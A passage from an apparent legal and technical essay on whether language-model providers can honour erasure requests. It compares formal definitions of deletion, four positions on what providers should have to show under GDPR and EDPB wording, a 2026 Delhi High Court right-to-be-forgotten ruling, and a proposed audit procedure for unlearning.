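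Formal definitions of deletion differ on whether they cover the company's own records. Cohen and colleagues review several. Deletion-as-control requires that what the company holds after the deletion look as it would if the person had never given it their data. Godin and Lamontagne's 2021 definition requires that what the company holds could be reproduced from what everyone other than that person and the company knows. The strict 2020 definition by Garg and colleagues covers both the company's records and everything outsiders see. Gao and colleagues later relaxed it so that outsiders may learn that a person deleted one of their two records, but not which one.

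GapVeil would fail any definition that covers the company's records, because the company still holds a model trained on Alice's data. A company that retrains from scratch without her data would pass the first two definitions, provided it also destroys the original model. These definitions are closer to the ordinary meaning of erasure than a test of the model's replies is.

### Which wording supports which test

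There are four main positions on what a provider should have to show, and each can draw on some legal wording.

| Position | What the provider has to show | Wording in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Attacks through the interface fail | The EDPB's condition on queries | The data may remain in the weights and files |
| Weights | Attacks on the weights fail as well | The EDPB's condition on direct extraction, and its view that data can be "absorbed" in parameters | Failed attacks don't prove that the data is gone |
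| Both versions | Comparing the two models doesn't expose the person | Means that "the controller or another person" is likely to use | Exact retraining can fail this test |
| Process | Records of what the provider erased and retrained | "Erasure", "retention" and the duty of accountability | The provider can forge records, and retraining is expensive |

The outputs-only position has gained support in India. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the Delhi High Court held on 29 May 2026, in *Laksh Singh Yadav versus Union of India and others*, that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. People can ask for personal information in online court records to be removed or masked if keeping it accessible disproportionately harms their privacy, dignity or reputation. The judgment concerns court records, and how it would apply to language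 models is open to debate among lawyers.

Several of the lawyers Mishra interviewed would focus on what a model reveals. Nikhil Narendran of the firm Trilegal said that models can't currently forget specific data completely, so the aim should be to stop them from reproducing or inferring it after a valid request. His claim is too strong, because a developer can retrain without the data, though the cost would usually be out of proportion to one person's request. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices wanted filters on replies, auditable compliance records and, where feasible, unlearning, as well as removal from future training data. Shiv Sapra of Kochhar & Co saw the real issue as whether the weights have absorbed the data.

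When harm comes from information being accessible, there is a good argument for testing a model's replies. If nobody can get an old conviction out of a chatbot, the chatbot no longer damages the person's reputation. This reasoning is harder to apply to the GDPR, because a provider can breach it by retaining personal data without disclosing any. A provider in Europe that relies only on a filter would have to argue either that its weights contain no personal data, which the EDPB would want tested with direct access, or that erasing the data is more than the law can reasonably require. The provider of a large model could probably make the second argument more honestly, but that argument becomes weaker as retraining and unlearning get cheaper.

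The position that an attacker may have both versions of the model has the least direct support in the wording, but it follows from the test of likely means whenever other people hold the old model. Wu and colleagues reconstructed deleted text by using two versions of a model, and this would count as a likely means much more readily for a published model than for a hosted one. The EDPB's list of attacks includes membership inference and reconstruction, so a provider that publishes a replacement should be ready to explain why comparing it with the old model won't expose the person who requested deletion.

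The process position fits the word "erasure" best, and it is the only one that covers training files and backups. However, a provider can delete plain copies and add a filter within days, but it may not train its next model for a year or more. Whether that wait is "undue delay" for data in the weights probably depends on what the model can still reveal in the meantime, so the weight test would still be relevant.

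A provider could combine these approaches for a single request without keeping the original model indefinitely. It would first delete the person's data from its files, except for one sealed copy for the audit, and block the data from appearing in the model's replies. Once the provider had an unlearned or retrained model, an auditor would compare it with the original on the person's records, using several wordings, and calibrate the comparison on partial deletions. The provider would then destroy the sealed copy, the original model and any tuned copies of it, and keep only the audit's results. The auditor would also have to record the destruction, because the new model's behaviour can't show that the old one is gone.
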